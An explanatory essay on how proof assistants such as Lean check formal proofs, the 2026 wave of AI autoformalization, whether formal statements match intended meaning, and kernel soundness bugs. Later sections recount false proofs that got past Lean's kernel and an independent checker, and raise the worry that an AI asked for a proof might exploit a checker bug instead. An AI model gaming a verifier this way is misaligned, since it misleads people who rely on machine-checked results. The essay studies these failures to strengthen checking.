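# What makes formal mathematics checkable, and whether it carries over to code, science, forecasting and advice

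## What does a computer do when it checks a proof?

Mathematicians normally publish proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read them and decide whether the argument holds. A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language with fixed rules, and the steps are small enough for a computer program to check instead. The program accepts or rejects the whole proof, applying the same rules whether a professor or an error-prone AI system wrote it.

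For decades, checking proofs by computer was mostly a theoretical ideal. In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program to check general mathematical proofs. In 2026 AI systems began to write formal proofs faster than people could read them. Computers now do much of the checking that human readers used to do. This raises the question of whether the properties that make a proof checkable exist outside mathematics, for instance in software, science, forecasting or advice.

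### Formal languages and formal proofs

A formal language has a fixed list of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. Harrison's *Formal Proof* (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2008) illustrates how this improves clarity. The English phrase "p and q or r" could mean either p ∧ (q ∨ r) or (p ∧ q) ∨ r, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", but the brackets in the formulas distinguish the two meanings.

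A proof system adds axioms and inference rules to the language. An axiom is a formula that any proof may use without justification. An inference rule is a pattern for deriving a new formula from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, takes a formula A and a formula A → B (read "if A, then B") and gives B. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the theorem. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits this definition, with modus ponens as the only rule, to the mathematician David Hilbert, who gave it about a hundred years ago.

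Many proofs also start from premises, which are assumptions that an argument uses and does not prove. Inside the proof a premise works just like an axiom. Take the three premises p, p → q and q → r, with r as the goal. Five lines are enough:

| Line | Formula | Reason given | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | premise | line 1 with the list of premises |
| 2 | p → q | premise | line 2 with the list of premises |
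| 3 | q → r | premise | line 3 with the list of premises |
| 4 | q | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 | the left side of line 2 with line 1, and its right side with line 4 |
| 5 | r | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 | the left side of line 3 with line 4, and its right side with line 5 |

Nothing in the last column requires knowing what p, q and r stand for. They could be claims about rain and wet streets or about prime numbers. The program looks up the lines that each reason cites and matches symbols, and it never needs more than three lines at a time.

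Suppose someone changes line 4 from q to r but leaves the reason as it was. The checker looks up line 2 and finds p → q. The left side matches line 1, but the right side is q, not r, so the checker rejects the proof. The formula r does follow from the three premises, as the original list shows, but modus ponens does not derive it from lines 1 and 2. The checker rejects a step that breaks the rules even if its conclusion is true.

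Another corruption reverses line 3 to r → q. The checker stops there because r → q is not among the premises. If someone also alters the premises to match, lines 1 to 4 pass, but line 5 fails because the left side of line 3 is now r, while line 4 is q. People often read implications backwards in ordinary argument, and a tired reader can easily miss the mistake.

Serious mathematics needs more rules than this, but still few. In *Formal Proof*, from the same issue of the *Notices*, Hales sets out a whole system, called HOL Light, on one page. It has ten inference rules, three axioms, and a way of adding definitions. One axiom concerns when two functions are equal, another guarantees an infinite collection of objects, and the third lets a proof pick an object with a given property whenever one exists. By 2008 Hales and Harrison had used HOL Light to prove theorems including the Jordan curve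 theorem (a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside) and the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers.

Fully formal proofs are hard to write because they are so long. Bourbaki, the French collective that tried to rebuild mathematics from its foundations, called full formalization "absolutely unrealizable". Hales cites a calculation that writing the number 1 in Bourbaki's basic symbols would take more than four trillion of them. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in strict Hilbert form. People needed software to fill in the small steps.

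### From statement to verdict in Lean

Such software is called a proof assistant. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are well-known examples. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

Work in Lean begins with a formal statement. A short example on Lean's home page first defines a prime as a number above 1 that is not divisible by any number strictly between 1 and itself. It then states the theorem `∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n`, which means that for every number n above 1 there is a prime k that divides n. The theorem still needs a proof before Lean will accept it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, stresses that even a false statement will compile,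 although no proof of it will.

Lean's users write proofs with the help of tactics, which are programs that build parts of a proof on request. In the prime-factor example, the author supplies the idea of splitting the problem into two cases. Either n is prime, and is its own prime factor, or n has a smaller divisor, and that divisor has a prime factor which also divides n. A tactic named `grind` fills in much of the routine detail. Tactics may search, try several routes and fail without affecting the final check.

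A successful run of tactics produces the proof object, the complete and explicit record of the proof. Lean stores it as an expression that looks like a fragment of a computer program. In Lean, a proof of p → q is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q, so modus ponens is just applying that function. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* prove modus ponens both directly and with tactics, and Lean ends up with the same expression, `fun f p => f p`, each time.

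In this notation, the five-line derivation becomes `h3 (h2 h1)`, where h1, h2 and h3 are names for the three premises. Inside the parentheses, h2 turns h1, a proof of p, into a proof of q. Then h3 turns that into a proof of r. The faulty version `h3 h1` fails because h3 accepts only proofs of q and h1 is a proof of p.

The last part is the kernel, the small component that alone determines whether Lean accepts a proof. It works out what the proof object proves and compares the result with the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the kernel can stay small because Lean first translates the user's notation into a much simpler core language, and the kernel deals only with that. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same arrangement in Rocq. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* notes that a compiler turns source code into a program that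 runs, whereas a proof assistant turns it into a yes or a no. In everyday use of Lean, the yes appears as a pair of blue check marks beside the theorem, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

With this design, most of the software doesn't have to be trusted. If a tactic has a bug, or an AI system writes nonsense, the kernel normally rejects the resulting proof object. An error in the kernel is more serious, and Lean's kernel turned out to have one in the summer of 2026.

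Most Lean proofs build on mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, rather than starting from the bare axioms. An author who needs a standard inequality, for example, can cite the library's version. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. Hales put its size in October 2026 at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. An earlier count in Lean Community's *Mathlib statistics* gave 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors, so either the library has grown very quickly or the two counts use different methods.

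Those 2.5 million lines are the short form, written with tactics and abbreviations. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a benchmark of independent checkers, uses the long form, an export of the entire library. The export has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. The fastest checker accepted all of it in 63 seconds.

### How formalization became routine in 2026

Until recently, people translated proofs into these systems by hand. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and roughly 500,000 lines. Autoformalization uses AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal version.

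Hales traces the change through a series of projects. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI system that needed human guidance whenever it got stuck, so Hales calls it only a "quasi-autoformalization". In January 2026 J. Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The first version had about 500,000 lines, as many as the Kepler project, and later pruning reduced it to about 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks.

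On September 4, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The AI system had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a formal proof along with the result, whereas the earlier projects on Hales's list had translated mathematics that experts had long accepted.

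On October 27 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed on November 4 and covers a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system for formalizing ordinary research papers. Separate AI agents write the formal statements, check their meaning, find reusable results in the library and construct the proofs. Its developers tried the system on 20 papers in mathematical optimization.

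### Two questions about a machine-checked proof

Suppose someone hands over a set of computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem of believing this claim into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem.

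A machine can answer the first question if the reader has grounds to trust the machine. The user of a proof assistant types a script, which is a set of instructions for finding a derivation with that particular tool. Pollack proposes that the tool write out the full derivation and that a second, much simpler program check it without searching. A doubtful reader can study the second program, which is far shorter than almost any serious formal proof.

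Pollack was answering a well-known 1979 objection by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. They had argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, through discussion and use, and that they can only accept a machine-checked proof on blind faith or disbelieve it. Pollack agreed about the social process but denied that machine checking rules it out, since different people can recheck the same derivation with different programs. His reply is persuasive, but he concedes that anyone who relies on a computer to check a proof also relies on empirical knowledge about physical machines, which a reader with pencil and paper does not need.

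No machine can settle the second question, because one side of the comparison is an informal idea in people's heads. A reader can settle it without reading the proof, but has to understand the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. For the prime-factor theorem, that means reading one line for the statement and one for the definition of a prime. For theorems about more elaborate objects, the chain of definitions can be very long, and a mistake anywhere in it changes what Lean has proved. Pollack imagined a perhaps distant future in which mathematicians share accepted formal definitions of all the basic notions and state new conjectures directly in those terms, so that the question no longer comes up.

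Mathlib is a partial step in that direction. According to Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean both review new code, so that definitions and statements mean what a mathematician would expect. AI-written libraries have grown too fast for people to review them this way. Axiom Math therefore keeps its version of the Stacks Project in two parts, one that people have compared with the original text and one that they haven't yet. Lean checks every proof in both parts, which answers Pollack's first question for the whole library. The second question has an answer only for the part that people have compared with the original.

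### Six features and four other fields

The check relies on six features. The statement is precise, so everyone knows in advance what would count as a proof of it. The checker is small enough for a person to read. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Each step can be checked separately, using only the few lines it cites. Anyone with the files can rerun the check and should get the same result. Finally, the axioms are fixed, so nobody has to argue about them in the middle of a proof.

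Other fields have some of these features and lack others. Software has an advantage because a computer program is already a formal text, but somebody still has to write down what the program is supposed to do. Scientists have no agreed axioms for the natural world and must measure it. A forecast can be as precise as any theorem, but nobody can check it before the date arrives. Advice may be the hardest to check, because the person who follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise.

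## Does a formal statement say what was meant?

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem can be stated in two or three. OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results lists twelve formal statements, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, so anyone checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages.

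Such a reader is asking Pollack's second question, "What theorem is it?" The answer depends on faithfulness, the agreement between a formal statement and what its author or reader meant.

### Mistakes in short statements

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, gave a two-line example in November 2026 that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` for all natural numbers a, b, c and n. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, so the statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be positive would repair it.

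People would notice this mistake quickly, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built three small examples. In one, Lean accepts 2 + 2 = 5 because the file uses a number system whose only member is 0, so both sides equal 0. In another, the file redefines the plus sign to add an extra 1. The third defines "prime" without requiring that a prime be at least 2, so Lean accepts a proof that 1 is prime. All three passed every automated check that Sonny ran, including one by a separately written kernel. A person has to read the statement and its definitions to notice the problem.

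Ordinary mathematical writing also leaves open choices that a translator into a formal language has to make. For example, *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six possible readings of the integral sign. They include the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals, which sum an area in different ways and don't apply to exactly the same functions. A mathematician can usually tell from context which one an author means. A translator who picks the wrong one still gets a statement that Lean will compile.

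### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

Min, He and colleagues point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that a real project often needs many interdependent definitions and supporting results before anyone can state the target theorem.

Buzzard's post on Xena gives two examples of formal statements that depend on a lot of code. The first is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, which somebody has proposed adding to Google DeepMind's public collection of formally stated conjectures. The proposed statement needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib, because mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects the conjecture is about. The second is Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the final statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of these lines contain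 the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that fit none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

He still thinks there is good evidence that the statement is right, and by far the strongest is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. This reasoning doesn't cover every mistake. If the library had defined one of the regular families too broadly, the list would include too much and the theorem would be easier to prove, so a successful proof wouldn't help detect the error.

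### OpenAI's catalogue of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, with results produced by an internal AI model. It announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers include some Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted by problem instead and found that 42% of the problems had a complete Lean certificate.

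A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main claim. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of the 290 results that came with code doesn't contain the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete. For instance, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still calls an impressive achievement. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same gap.

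For the remaining 250 or so, the formal statement may well match the paper, but somebody has to compare the two. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done so. A month later Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't done it systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Papers without formal proofs carry a more familiar risk, which is that the argument itself is wrong. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A kernel would normally reject a step with a wrong sign, so the case shows the kind of error that formal checking can catch. It is weak evidence that the formalized papers are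 more reliable, though, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals. More than half the released papers had no Lean code, so that mistake could easily have fallen among them by chance.

### Trusting the theorem and trusting the written proof

That same month, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) made a sharper criticism, distinguishing two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and an AI system uses the written proof as a guide to find any Lean proof of it. The second is to translate an entire text, including its definitions and arguments, so that the Lean version means the same thing throughout. Success at the first task, which is easier, doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

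They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the true claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who treated Lean's acceptance of that proof as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the original was valid.

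Their main case is OpenAI's result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In one lemma, the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two arguments also sum different infinite series. The paper and the code give different bounds for an expression involving the fluid's pressure, too. The code's bound contains an extra quantity, which measures how steeply the velocity varies, and the code proves this bound differently.

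These mismatches are real, and they undermine any claim that Lean has checked OpenAI's paper line by line, but they don't undermine the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A reader who wants to trust the theorem can ignore the intermediate lemmas and look at the two final statements, which OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* summarizes in a sentence each. The first is that, for fluid filling all of space with any given positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is a similar claim about fluid in a space that repeats periodically. If the Lean versions of these two sentences are faithful, the theorem is correct even if the paper has many errors.

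### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with a textbook author who defines n as the smallest natural number for which a particular polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is true of any number r. But n, and therefore r, may not exist. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without one.

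A faithful translator should notice this and refuse to translate the statement, but a careless one can still write Lean code that compiles. Lean has a function that finds the smallest number in a set and returns 0 when the set is empty. With that function, n becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean confirms the identity for a number the author never defined.

The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can answer it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a machine with a perfect solver for the halting problem couldn't always decide whether n exists when the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. Their proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no general method can tell whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. They add more conditions of the form "for every" and "there is"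 to construct families of questions at every level of an infinite hierarchy of difficulty. A translator that always gave a right answer, either a faithful translation or a refusal, would have to handle all these families, which is what the phrase "harder than any computational problem" means.

The mathematics is sound, but it only rules out a translator that never fails on any text, including texts built to contain unsolvable questions. It doesn't estimate how often such questions appear in ordinary papers. A translator could instead stop when it can't determine the right translation. For example, Lean has another function for picking the smallest number, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator restricted to that function might get stuck on some meaningful sentences, but it wouldn't give n a value when no such number exists.

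Bastounis and colleagues also quote several Lean users who examined Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, which Lean had accepted. For one book, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had formal versions, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

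The paper doesn't seem to have received a detailed published reply so far. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a related complaint in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which discusses the OpenAI catalogue. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to know a result by studying it and trying to doubt it. That is a good reason to want a correct written proof as well, but not a reason to doubt the theorem.

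### Three defences

Someone who wants a proof can write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Lean has a tool for this called comparator. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the theorem, its definitions and the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. A person or an AI system submits a solution, and comparator checks that it proves the same theorem from the same definitions, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. If the theorem in the challenge file were about 2 + 2 in the ordinary natural numbers, comparator would reject both of Sonny's fake versions.

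The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be "malicious", including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. In a December 2025 discussion, Rute (2025) described a proposal to use the same idea against cranks. Every open problem from two collections would get its own file, so that anyone could quickly show a claimant that the submitted code had changed the theorem. On lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark, reviewers examine each new problem carefully, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically.

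Comparator matches one formal statement against another, so somebody still has to check that the challenge file states what was meant. In OpenAI's catalogue, the challenge file for paper 194 contains the corollary instead of Lech's conjecture. According to noze, OpenAI marked the review status in the August release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the reviewing.

Authors can help readers check a definition by proving test lemmas, which are small theorems already known to hold for the intended concept. For primes, an author might prove that 2 is prime and that 1 and 4 are not. Sonny's faulty definition would fail on the number 1. For a sporadic group, the author could prove that it has the right number of elements, which mathematicians have known for decades. Tests can miss an error in a case that nobody thought to try, but they are much quicker to read than thousands of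 lines of definitions.

Well-reviewed libraries further reduce the reading needed. An author who states a theorem with mathlib's definitions can rely on the experts who reviewed them and on the many later theorems that use them. The preferred problems for lean-eval therefore need at most about a page of definitions beyond mathlib. However, one wrong definition in a shared library affects everything built on it.

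### Fixing the question in advance outside mathematics

Other fields also try to settle what counts as success before the work begins. Programmers write specifications, and forecasters write rules for how a question will resolve. In science, the closest counterpart to a challenge file is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis in a public registry before they see the data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan and notice if the researchers replaced a failed hypothesis with one that happened to succeed.

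Researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found only two without deviations. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (Van den Akker et al., 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and about a fifth changed the direction of one, for example from an expected increase to an expected decrease.

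Some of these changes were probably sensible. A study can lose participants or a measuring device can break, whereas no outside event can force a mathematician to change a theorem halfway through. But no program compares a study's paper with its plan and rejects a mismatch. Plans are written in ordinary language and are often vague, and a busy peer reviewer may never open them.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided that the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. Even when researchers follow the plan, it may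 not measure what they meant to measure. A team can specify exactly how it will score a happiness questionnaire, and the score may still be a poor measure of happiness.

Requests for advice are rarely even this precise. Someone who asks whether to accept a job in another city may care about money, friends, boredom and a partner's career, without knowing how to weigh them. Parts of the request can be precise, such as a minimum salary or a maximum commute, and anyone can check an answer against those. But the person usually wants a choice that will still seem right in a few years, and may want different things by then. An adviser can propose a clearer goal, such as the highest income over ten years, and give very good advice on reaching it, but the person still has to decide whether it is the right goal.

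## Why trust a small checking program?

A reader who accepts the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem still has to rely on a program to check Anthropic's proof of it, and programs have bugs. In 1997, Pollack advised relying on a program short enough to study.

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. A single one can be enough to let a user prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In Lean, the proposition `False` should have no proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, a user can derive every other statement from it, including 2 + 2 = 5 and the negation of any theorem in mathlib.

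### Keeping the proof or keeping only the theorem

The de Bruijn criterion, named after the designer of Automath, requires that a small, simple program can check proofs independently. To meet it, a proof assistant has to write out the whole proof object. Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that someone who completely distrusts a proof can then write a checker for it and need trust only that checker and the logic itself. Lean and Rocq both produce proof objects.

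Proof objects take up a lot of space. In 1972 they easily filled the memory of the computer that ran Stanford LCF, an early proof assistant by Robin Milner, because the machine could address little more than one megabyte. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the program carry out each step and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. His colleague Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

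If the program throws the proof away, something else has to guarantee that the theorem is genuine. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and pieces of text. Milner added a type for theorems and made it abstract, so only a few functions in the kernel can create values of that type. Some of these functions return axioms. Another applies modus ponens to two existing theorems and returns the result as a new one. A tactic can call these functions any number of times, but the language rejects any code that would create a theorem in another way. Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4 all use this design, which is called the LCF architecture.

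In such a system, the five-line derivation from the first section takes two calls to the modus ponens function. The first receives p → q and p, and returns q. The caller supplies only the inputs and the function works out the conclusion, so nobody can write r on line 4 by mistake. If someone reverses the third premise to r → q, the second call fails because q doesn't match r.

| | De Bruijn criterion | LCF architecture |
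|---|---|---|
| What the system keeps | the whole proof object | the theorem |
| How a sceptic can recheck it | with any independent checker | by running the proof script again in the proof assistant |
| What the sceptic has to trust | the logic, the chosen checker, and the compiler and computer that run it | the logic, the kernel, the language that protects the theorem type, and the compiler and computer |

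In both cases the trusted base also includes the theorem's statement and definitions. Naskrecki notes in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that neither design is automatically sound. One wrong rule in the kernel can make either one unsound.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to build the smallest useful checker they could, and counted every line that a user would have to trust. Their checker checks proofs that a program is safe to run on the Sparc processor. The trusted base came to just under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 contained the axioms and the definitions of "safe" and of what the processor's instructions do, and did no checking themselves.

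They also cite a finding that early web browsers had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their trusted base would contain roughly one bug, and the Java systems they mention for comparison, with 50,000 to 200,000 lines, would contain 17 to 67. This is a crude estimate, since programmers probably take more care over a proof checker than over a browser, but even a short program can easily have a bug.

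### The bugs of 2026

For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* that this changed when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner also describes a new worry that an AI system told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof.

De Moura's *Who Watches the Provers?*, published in March, and Stérin's *In search of falsehood* discuss seven bugs in Rocq's kernel that people found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In April, kirancodes used a Claude agent and several testing tools to attack lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original (*log who watches the watchers*). In 105 million test runs, they found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. The lean-zip proof didn't cover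 the runtime.

Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which Lean's developers fixed on July 22. According to Lean's release note, a malicious program that could use this bug already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did a copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language,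 Rust.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why the proof was worthless. Lean's kernel had left out a check on an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but Kumar's week-old copy had an unrelated bug that the current version no longer had. The false proof used both bugs to get past both programs. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean bug was more serious than the one six days earlier because, according to Lean's release note for the fix, it could also get a false proof past comparator.

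Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with a cybersecurity AI system. They found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. The search continued into August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on August 24.

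In September a bug turned up outside the kernel. Five days after Anthropic announced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof. While trying out AI code review, the security company had found the bug in a low-level text-handling function that few readers would have considered part of the trusted base.

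DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three critics whom Pollack answered in 1997, think the summer's events support their original case. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that formal checking only moves trust to places where readers can't see it. In their view, anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the language model that found it, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They also fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma in a shared library corrupts everything built on it.

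They are right about the software around the kernel, as the September bug showed. But nobody has to trust the language model, because the kernel checks the proof whoever wrote it. They also blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots". That description fits lean4lean, but nanoda's bug was unrelated to the kernel's, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. As for the collapse, people can recheck a whole library after each repair. The repaired kernel still accepts all of mathlib, so none of the proofs there depended on the bugs fixed so far.

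### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he calls proof objects dead weight. They are supposed to be useful because a second program can check them, but he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz episode, Nanoda had failed to catch the error too.

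He also argues that systems with proof objects tend to have complicated kernels, and that the bugs come from this complexity. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number gives another. In a nested inductive type, the definition refers to itself inside some other type, as when each node of a family tree holds a list of smaller family trees. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types. Paulson says several earlier bugs in Rocq came from built-in rules for recursive functions.

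Isabelle and the HOL systems start from a few axioms and construct such types out of simpler objects. The construction is tedious, and Paulson compares it to breaking rocks, but it takes place outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, his own system, too, and he doesn't claim it is immune.

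De Moura answered part of the objection in a postmortem two days later, though he didn't mention Paulson. He maintains that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a bug in each of two programs. He also defends proof objects on security grounds, because they let the kernel run in a separate process from any code an attacker has written, whereas an LCF kernel normally shares a process with the tactics that call it.

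Nanoda's success with the later bugs weakens Paulson's claim that second checkers don't help, although those bugs were found by a deliberate search, not through false proofs that somebody had submitted. His criticism of complicated kernels has held up better, and Lean's developers have acted on much the same idea. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and in August Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type from five basic ones, with proofs that the results behave correctly.

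Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom the checker has to guard against. In 2022 Paulson wrote that designing a proof assistant to withstand deliberate fraud "smacks of paranoia". A small LCF kernel protects very well against honest mistakes, but a hostile author is a different problem, and a more realistic one now that anyone can ask an AI model to look for bugs. Still, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

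### What "proven consistent" means

Lean's developers set out to prove that a checker had no bugs. On October 15, de Moura (2026) announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche was one of the programs people used to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared a few weeks later.

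"Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each Lean type corresponds to a set and each object of that type corresponds to a member of the set. Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves, so each statement also corresponds to a set, and its proofs correspond to members of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

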